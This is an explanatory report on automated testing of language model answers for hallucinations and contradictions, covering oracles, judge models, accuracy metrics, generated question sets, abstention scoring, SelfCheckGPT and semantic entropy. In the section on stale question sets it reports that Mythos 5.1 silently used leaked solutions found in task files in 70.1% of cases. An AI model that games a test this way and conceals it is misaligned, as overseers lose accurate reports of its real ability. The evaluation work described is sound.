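# Automated tests for contradictions, factual errors and hallucinations in language model answers

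## What counts as a hallucination, and what can a test compare an answer with?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the assistants that many banks, hospitals and law firms now give to staff and customers. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as well as a true one. Automated tests are meant to catch false answers without a person reading every answer. A program asks the model questions, or collects its answers to real users, and applies a fixed procedure to decide which answers pass.

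The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible option, and the software then makes a weighted random draw. Neither step compares the resulting statement with the facts. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should in theory always take the most likely token. Above zero, less likely tokens can also be drawn.

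The probabilities come from training the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this kind of training produces false statements even when every training text is true. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. In a simplified setting, the error rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, but it will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. Later stages of training reduce such errors. But most of the benchmarks that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't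 know"), so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. When the team asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave wrong answers: ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Factual errors, unsupported claims and contradictions

A factual error is a statement that is false, regardless of what text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when Jon Fosse won it.

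An unsupported claim is a statement that the supplied or cited source does not back, whether or not it is true. For example, suppose a news article reports that a company called TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, against the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. If a summary adds that TechCorp cut jobs, that claim is unsupported even if the company did cut jobs.

A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true under the same conditions. Both statements can appear in one answer, as when the first paragraph gives TechCorp's revenue as $2.1 billion and the last gives it as $2.3 billion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, count such a pair only if the answer leaves the conflict unresolved. The statements can also appear in separate answers. In the earlier paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times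 for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. An answer can also contradict the user's input, as when the summary says TechCorp beat analysts' expectations and the input says it did not.

Because most answers mix good and bad statements, many tests check each claim separately. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that one can check as true or false by itself. The Murakami answer, for example, also made a true claim about the themes of his novels. The choice of unit affects the results. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, warns that scores with similar names can measure quite different abilities when one counts whole answers and another counts passages or claims.

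Researchers disagree about which of these faults to call hallucinations. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word for false, contradictory and fabricated content. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses it only for answers that conflict with the training data or the input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date and wrong, but it is not a hallucination by this definition because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. The model answers Paris, where the Games were actually held, but this counts as a hallucination because it conflicts with the document.

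Liu and colleagues propose a definition that leaves the point of disagreement for the evaluator to decide. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the answer and $C(y)$ the set of claims in the answer. The evaluator picks a reference $W$, such as a document, a database or the official list of laureates, and a policy $P$ that determines which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim $c$ then has a status $T_{W,P}(x,c)$: true, false or unknown. The answer is a hallucination with respect to $W$ and $P$ if at least one claim in $C(y)$ is false. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The answer is a hallucination if $W$ is the passage but correct if $W$ is the real world. An unknown claim does not by itself make an answer a hallucination, so an operator who wants the source to support every sentence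 of a summary has to add that rule.

A test can give wrong results if it compares answers with a different reference from the one intended. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that automatic labeling for factual correctness tended to mark correct answers as hallucinations when they went beyond the reference text. After the researchers removed the extra material from the answers, the share of correct answers wrongly marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

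The broad sense of hallucination is the practical one for an organisation that is responsible for what its system tells people. In this sense, a hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the sources it should be based on. Test designers still have to specify whether a test looks for false statements or unsupported ones.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

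A software test has four parts: an input, the program, its output, and an oracle, which is whatever the test uses to decide whether the output is correct (Mughal and Bilal, 2026, *LLM-Based Test Oracles*). The oracle is easy to define for a function that identifies leap years, because the function should always return "false" for 1900.

Language models break this arrangement in several ways. One is that their answers vary from run to run, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size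 of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The engineers removed the variation by rewriting the code that does this arithmetic, but an operator who rents a model over the internet cannot do the same. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts on the older model gpt-4o-mini. The number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero, and 99% at 0.7.

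Answers can differ in wording without differing in quality. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs of the same task, even though users cannot set the model's temperature. But a simple test cannot distinguish harmless variation from a fault. Queens is part of New York City, so a test that requires the exact words "Queens, New York" fails eight correct answers. Bollineni (2026), in *How to Test Conversational AI*, a guide for software testers, makes the same point with two acceptable replies about a lost password. One directs the user to the "Forgot Password" option on the login page, and the other also mentions the instructions in the follow-up email. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare the result to what programmers call a flaky test, which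 passes and then fails although nobody has changed the system.

Often a test has no expected result to compare an answer with, because nobody has written down the right answer to every question customers will ask. Testers call this the oracle problem. It is older than language models, since finding the correct output by hand also takes too much work for many conventional programs.

### Five things to compare an answer with

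An operator can choose among five oracles for a model's answers, and many suites combine them.

- A stored answer, fixed in advance for each question: "Jon Fosse" for the 2023 Nobel Prize. This is the most direct comparison, but someone has to know the answer beforehand, and answers age. "Tokyo" was correct for the latest Summer Olympics until July 2024. Stored answers can also be wrong from the start, as Bang and colleagues found in TruthfulQA, a widely used question set.
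- An outside source, such as an encyclopaedia, a database of court rulings or a web search. It covers questions that nobody foresaw, provided the test finds the right passage and the passage is right.
- The operator's own documents. Many systems search a collection of manuals or policies and place the passages they find in front of the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A test can then ask whether those passages back the answer. It measures support and leaves truth aside, so if the manual has an error in it, an answer that repeats the error passes.
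- The model's other answers. Of Kalai's three birthdays at most one could be right, and a test can establish that without knowing the date. A related method uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how answers must relate when the question changes in a known way: if a model places town A north of town B, it should place B south of A. Neither method catches a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives again each time.
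- The model's internal state, meaning the numbers, or activations, that it computes on the way to each token. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) takes this route. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. It needs access to the model's inner workings, which companies that sell models over the internet generally withhold. It also needs training answers that already carry a label of right or wrong, so it inherits the mistakes of whatever oracle supplied the labels.

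Since exact matching fails, another model usually does the comparison. An entailment model takes two texts and labels whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In an example from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, so the label should be "contradicts". If the summary adds the tower's height and the document does not give it, the label should be "neutral", and checking the height requires an outside source.

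A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer, usually given the question, some grading rules and a stored answer or source. It can handle freely worded answers and explain its verdict, but it makes mistakes, and Wang and colleagues found judges less reliable on contradictions than on surface faults such as repetition. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies of language models as software testers, object to treating the judge as the oracle, because "LLM as a judge" describes how a test reaches a verdict, not why anyone should trust it. A judge can compare the answer with the insurance policy if the policy is in its prompt, but if it has only the question and the answer, it relies on what it learned in training, which may have the same gaps as the model under test.

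### The parts of a suite

A suite is a collection of checks and the software that runs them. Suppose an insurer's assistant answers customers from its policy documents. The suite's inputs are questions that staff wrote, a program generated or customers asked. They are sorted into input groups, such as "claims deadlines" or "cover abroad", each with its own error rate. The suite collects answers using the same prompt and documents as the live service, and may run each question several times because answers vary. If the assistant is an agent, meaning it also takes actions such as looking up an account, the suite should keep a record of those steps too, since Huo and colleagues point out that many failures are visible only in that record.

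An entailment or judge model then compares each claim with the oracle, which here is the policy documents. The score is the share of claims that the documents support, so an answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8. A threshold turns the score into a decision, and at a threshold of 0.9 this answer fails. The last part is a report, such as a table of failure rates by input group or an alert for a person to review one answer.

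The insurer can run these checks before release or during live use. A release test is a fixed set of checks run before a new model, prompt or document collection goes into use. It can take hours, repeat every question and rely on stored answers. A live monitor checks real answers while customers are using the system. Most of these have no stored answer to compare with, so the monitor has to use the other four oracles. If it is to stop a bad answer before the customer reads it, it has perhaps a few seconds. A live monitor can check answers to questions that the release test's writers did not think of, but only once customers have begun to ask them.

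### Measuring how good a check is

Suppose a check has gone through 100 answers, and experts then establish that 20 of them are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the check flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is a poor guide because a check that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of the 100 answers, and this check is right on only 88.

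All these figures depend on the threshold. If the insurer lowers it to flag more answers, both recall and the false-alarm rate go up. Researchers compare checks without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a check scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. With 20 wrong and 80 right answers, there are 1,600 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. If the wrong answer has the more suspect score in 1,440 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike precision, the AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are, so a check with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms on a system that is seldom wrong.

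## How can test questions with known answers be produced automatically?

A program can take a fact from a database or document and write a question that the fact answers. This avoids most of the work of writing thousands of questions and answers by hand, which is slow and has to be repeated when the facts change. Operators can also collect questions that a model has already answered incorrectly.

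### Questions from a database of facts

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Drowzee that starts with facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. Drowzee stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The team collected 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 entities.

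Models usually get questions about a single well-known fact right, so Drowzee derives new facts from the old ones. It has four basic rules, which it can also combine:

- Inverse: asteroid 4769 Castalia follows 4768 Hartley in the catalogue, so Hartley precedes Castalia.
- Symmetry: if France borders Spain, Spain borders France.
- Transitivity: if a town lies in a county and the county lies in a state, the town lies in the state.
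- Negation: if the database does not contain a fact, the fact is false.

The negation rule is the least reliable, because no database is complete. If Wikidata lists only four of an author's five prizes, Drowzee will store "no" as the answer to a question about the fifth, and a model that correctly answers "yes" will fail the test.

Drowzee then fits each derived fact into a template, for example "Is it true that ⟨Subject⟩ and ⟨Object⟩ share ⟨Relation⟩?", and a language model corrects the grammar. Swapping in an antonym gives a second question, which is stored with the opposite answer. This takes little effort, but the stored answer can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the first question asks whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms, and the stored answer is "yes". The second asks whether they have different symptoms, and the stored answer is "no".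 But Crohn's is a disease of the gut and Huntington's is a disease of the brain. They can share some symptoms and still differ in most, so a doctor would answer "yes" to both questions.

Drowzee uses a separate set of rules to derive the answers to questions about time. The paper's example asks whether the original series of the cartoon *Ben 10*, which ran from 2005 to 2008, aired at some point between the first and the third year after 2000. For a starting year $t$, the answer is "yes" if at least one year from $t+1$ to $t+3$ falls between 2005 and 2008, so $t$ must be between $2005-3=2002$ and $2008-1=2007$. The year 2000 is outside that range, so the answer is "no". Because Drowzee computes the whole range, it can produce as many "yes" and "no" questions as it needs by picking different starting years. Claude 3.5 gave the correct dates for the series but still got the question wrong, writing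 that the dates "clearly" fell between 2001 and 2003.

### Grading the reasons as well as the verdict

A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. Drowzee therefore asks for a verdict ("yes", "no" or "I don't know") and a list of the facts behind it. An "I don't know" passes. For any other answer, a program turns the listed facts into triples and compares them with the triples behind the question, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

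$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Drowzee computes it once for the entities and once for the relations between them. If either score is below 0.8, Drowzee counts the answer as a hallucination.

This catches errors that checking only the verdict would miss. One question asked whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi took part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, and Llama 2 correctly answered "yes". But it gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960 and said he had fought in Chechnya and Ukraine, although he died in 1945.

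The formula can also fail a correct answer. If the stored reasoning has four facts and a model lists the same four plus two more that are true and relevant, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, and the answer fails. Li and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of the answers below the threshold are real hallucinations, but they chose the threshold using the same 270 answers from which they made this estimate, so the true figure may well be lower.

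The researchers tested nine models on 1,800 time questions and 7,200 ordinary questions covering nine domains, from health to mathematics. Hallucination rates on the ordinary questions ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for Mistral-7B. On the time questions, they ranged from 16.7% for GPT-4 to 39.2% for the larger Llama 2 model. The time questions look easier partly because some ask whether an event did *not* happen in a given year, and no model failed more than 9% of those.

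An operator can learn little about a current system from these rates because the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). About half of the hallucinations on ordinary questions came from faulty inference, as with *Ben 10*, and newer models that write out their reasoning first may avoid many of these. In a small example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

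Clumsy questions probably also caused some of the failures. One template produced a question about whether Canada "could have been under jurisdiction by the 1874 Canadian federal election". The stored answer was "yes", but it is hard to say what the question means. Anyone who builds a test set this way should have a person read a random sample of the questions before trusting the scores.

*Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) presents KonTest, a related tool built on a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities joined by relations. KonTest uses metamorphic relations by asking about the same fact in several equivalent wordings, and it checks each answer against both the graph and the model's other answers. Across four models of the GPT-3.5 generation, 1,917 of 9,979 test inputs (19.2%) produced errors. GPT-3.5 was only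 60% to 68% effective at supplying the knowledge for such tests, so a model of that quality is a poor replacement for the graph.

### Questions from an operator's own documents

An insurer needs test questions about its own policies, which are in documents rather than a public database. *THaMES* (Liang, Arun and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that turns a collection of PDF, text or CSV files into a test set.

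THaMES splits the documents into blocks of text and picks blocks at random, giving a block that it has already used $c$ times a weight of $1/(c+1)$. This favors less-used blocks, so the questions spread over the whole collection. GPT-4o-mini then writes simple questions about the chosen blocks. For example, if a policy gives customers 30 days to report a theft, a simple question would ask for the deadline. THaMES can rewrite it into harder types, such as a "situational" question, where a customer whose bicycle was stolen on 1 March asks on 15 April whether it is too late to report it. After a filtering step, GPT-4o-mini writes the correct answer using the original text.

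The last step is to write wrong answers. THaMES generates several for each question, scores them with an entailment model and a second model that measures factual consistency, and keeps the one with the lowest total score. The operator can then show a model either the correct or the wrong answer and ask whether it is a hallucination. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the 2,100 items the researchers generated from news, academic papers and Wikipedia, GPT-4o was right 60.8% of the time and three smaller models between 43.6% and 58.8%.

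The weak point is that the same model writes the question and the stored answer. If GPT-4o-mini misreads an exclusion in the policy, every later answer will be judged against that misreading. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits the quality of the data, and suggest having people check some of it. It makes sense for an insurer to start with the items that the live assistant fails, since someone has to look at those anyway. But this will miss stored answers that are wrong in the same way as the assistant's, so staff should also read some of the items that it passes.

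### Questions from past failures

When programmers fix a bug, they usually add a regression test, which would have caught the bug, and run it on every later version. An operator can do the same with false answers. When a customer or reviewer reports one, staff remove personal details, establish the right answer and save the question with the conversation that preceded it. They then include the question in the tests for every release.

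OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a large version of this. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and ran them on the new model. It measured how often the new answer contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. Checking for the repeated error is much easier to automate because the checker knows which false statement to look for, whereas checking for any error means checking everything in the answer. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

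OpenAI warns that these are not the rates users see in everyday use. Suppose a model gets 2% of a million answers wrong, and users flag 1,000 of those 20,000 errors. A test set made from the 1,000 flagged conversations contains only the first model's failures, so a new model that still fails on 30% of them may have an everyday error rate far below 2%. The set also leaves out every error that users did not notice, and those may be more harmful.

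A test set built from one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. Answers vary from run to run, so the set will contain questions that the old model got wrong once but would usually get right. The old model would therefore seem to improve if it were simply rerun. The set is also harder for that model than for a rival with different weaknesses. OpenAI similarly says that earlier models score low on its tests of resistance to malicious prompts because the attacks were designed to beat them. If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, part of Astra's advantage could have the same cause. An operator can reduce the problem by pooling failures from several models and adding a random sample of ordinary questions.

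The card gives too little detail for outsiders to judge how much this matters for Astra. In the *Fortune* report *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card does not even give the number of test items. Forlini also found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which would be large relative to a rate of 4.2%. With 500 independent test items, chance alone gives such a rate a margin of about 1.8 points either way, and with 5,000 items about 0.6 points. Without the number of items, readers can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is more than chance.

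### How to score "I don't know"

A known answer determines whether a reply is right or wrong, but not how to score an abstention. Drowzee counts every abstention as correct, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. Most benchmarks have the opposite fault of rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

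Their solution is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence that the operator wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering raises the expected score if this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$. The $pt$ terms cancel, which leaves $p>t$. So to maximize its expected score, a model should answer exactly when its confidence is above the threshold.

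The penalty is 1 point for $t=0.5$, 3 for $t=0.75$ (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 for $t=0.9$. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering at $t=0.5$ and loses 0.6 at $t=0.75$.

The choice of penalty can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while model B gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold $t$ | Score of A | Score of B |
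|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −20 | 30 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −200 | −30 |

The same thing happens with real models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results on AA-Omniscience. This is a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without a web search. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

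The increase in wrong answers was therefore about as large as the increase in right ones. A benchmark that counts only right answers would put Mythos 5.1 ahead, but one with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers would put it clearly behind. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a hospital and a quiz app should not choose the same penalty. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a starker example. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience both for accuracy and on the index that balances right answers against wrong ones, but it ranked 15th on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

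Different mixes of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can also produce the same net score. A model could score 0.57 with 57% right answers, no wrong ones and 43% abstentions, or with 78.5% right answers, 21.5% wrong ones and no abstentions. Operators should therefore record all three shares, as Anthropic does in a separate chart.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the threshold and the penalty, as some school exams do. Otherwise the model has to guess how cautious to be. But stating the rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined this in Google's open model Gemma 27B. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it adjusted, but it gave its own confidence too little weight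 and was more cautious than the rule required. An operator can test for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether the answers the model still gives are right often enough for each threshold.

### Why question sets go out of date

Some stored answers become false because the world changes. If Haruki Murakami wins a Nobel Prize, the answer to every question about whether he has one must change from "no" to "yes". Automatic generation has a clear advantage here, since Drowzee can download the latest Wikipedia data and derive its answers again. An insurer can likewise link each question to the policy paragraph it came from and regenerate the question when someone edits that paragraph. Adding a date to the question ("as of March 2026") keeps the old answer valid, but the test no longer covers what customers are asking now.

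Other stored answers were wrong from the start, and these distort results more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the stored answers are wrong and a model always fails on those questions because it gives the true answer. If it makes real errors on 20% of the rest, its measured error rate is 24%, and most of the failures are real errors. If a better model makes real errors on only 1% of the rest, its measured rate is about 6%, and more than four in five failures come from wrong stored answers. The set can then hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, a set of medical conversations little more than a year old, is close to such a limit for the best models, and recommends a newer version instead. It also warns against comparing scores across its system cards, because the graders and datasets change. An operator who changes a question set should rerun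 the old model on the new version before concluding that a newer model is better.

Once someone publishes a question with its answer, the pair can also end up in the text that companies use to train the next model. That model may then answer the question correctly from memory but still fail on similar ones. Anthropic used the public part of AA-Omniscience, and the training data of Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, so that data could include any item that was online before then. This does not show that the score is inflated, but a private set of questions would give stronger evidence.

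An agent can also find a leaked answer during the test. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solution was already in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user. A test that checks only the final answer would count these cases as successes.

The safest questions are those written after the model was trained. Li and colleagues wrote some about events after June 2023, which the training data of the models they tested did not cover. They gave GPT-3.5 a list of that year's wildfires, almost all without dates, and asked whether the fires in North Africa had happened first. The model answered "yes" because those fires were first on the list. It should have abstained, because the list did not contain the answer.

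Operators can cause leakage themselves by using failed test questions to repair the system. Liang and colleagues put failed questions into the prompt as examples in one experiment, and used them to train a small Llama model further in another. The retrained model caught every hallucination in the recognition test, but its accuracy was 49.8% because it called practically every answer a hallucination. Operators can still reuse a question to check that the repair worked on it, but to find out whether the system has improved more generally, they need other questions on the same topics that haven't been used in prompts or training.

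## What does a model's own uncertainty reveal about an answer?

A live monitor can ask the model the same question again and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain in *SELFCHECKGPT* why invented answers tend to vary. Suppose a model continues the text "Lionel Messi is a". Messi's profession appears often in training text, so "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so a model that samples its next word at random from these probabilities can pick a different profession each time.

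If a question has only one right answer and a model gives conflicting answers when asked it several times, at least one of those answers is wrong. Getting the same answer each time is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues built this idea into a tool called SelfCheckGPT, which later detectors such as MetaQA have used as a standard of comparison. It takes the answer that the user will see and draws $N$ more answers to the same prompt, 20 in the main experiment. A judge model then reads one sentence of the original answer next to one of the samples, and replies whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The score of sentence $i$ is the average over the samples:

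$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

Here $x_i^n$ is the verdict on sentence $i$ and sample $n$. If 15 of 20 samples support a sentence and 5 do not, the sentence scores 0.25. A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with an entailment model and averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested ways to detect errors in 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The methods were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score 73 out of 100, matching the percentage of sentences with errors. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 with a judge and 92.5 with an entailment model, while the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5.

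A harder task was to find the entirely made-up sentences in passages that were partly true. Guessing would score 29.7, and SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2. When the researchers gave the judge the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the score rose to 65.3. So an operator who has a good source should use it and reserve resampling for questions that the sources don't cover.

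The judge compares each sentence with each sample separately, so checking a typical passage of about eight sentences against 20 samples takes about 160 calls. Four samples worked almost as well as 20. The correlation with the annotators' scores for whole passages was 0.76 instead of 0.78.

SelfCheckGPT can also penalise true details that the model mentions only some of the time. If a footballer's biography correctly names his first school but none of the samples mentions it, the judge will answer "no" for every sample and the sentence will get the worst possible score.

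### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model repeatedly asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

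The simplest approach would be to count distinct texts, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would then count as three different answers. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. The semantic entropy is then

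$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the program can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, after adjusting for length. Otherwise it uses the share of the answers that fall in the group, which worked about as well in the team's tests.

Suppose a customer asks how long a policy allows for reporting a theft, and ten samples split into seven that give 30 days, two that give 14 and one that gives 60. Then

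$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80.$$

The entropy is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with $p=1$, and since $\ln 1=0$, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, the entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

This entropy describes the question, so it is 0.80 whether the assistant replied "30 days" or "60 days". SelfCheckGPT would score "30 days" at 0.3 and "60 days" at 0.9 against the same ten samples. An operator can use the entropy to identify risky questions, but should also look at how many samples agree with a particular reply when deciding whether to send it.

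The uncertainty estimate depends on how the program groups answers, which it can wrongly separate or combine. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and so reported uncertainty where there was none. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the Oxford research group OATML describes the opposite error, in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer when the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames.

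Some questions also have several right answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, gives the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction, so a model that varies between them has not made a mistake.

### How well semantic entropy worked in 2024

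Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023, versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, school mathematics and real Google searches. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld the passages containing the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and one more at temperature 0.1, and graded only the last as right or wrong.

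Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, with some solved examples in the prompt. An AUROC of 0.79 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but many errors would remain among the answers that pass.

For long answers, the team added a step that avoids SelfCheckGPT's difficulty with details that appear only once. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split these into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, such as where the person went to school. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This method did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

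OATML estimates that drawing the samples and comparing them takes around ten times as much computation as a plain answer. A service can draw the samples in parallel, so the extra computation is a bigger problem than the delay, and few operators will want to run the test on every question.

### Working with fewer samples

Drawing five samples instead of ten saves computation but is more likely to miss rare meanings. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and each of four others 5% of the time. The true entropy is 0.78. With five samples, there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that all of them give the common answer, which makes the measured entropy 0. With ten samples, the chance is 11%.

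Several papers from 2026 propose corrections for meanings that the sample missed. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old idea in statistics. If many meanings have turned up only once, there are probably more that have not turned up yet. In its simplest form, the estimate uses the share of samples whose meaning occurred only once as the probability that the next sample will have a new meaning. For the theft question above, that share is one in ten, so the estimated number of meanings is $3/(1-0.1)$, or about 3.3 instead of 3. The paper's method, SHADE, combines a refined version of this estimate with a measure of how strongly the sampled answers entail one another.

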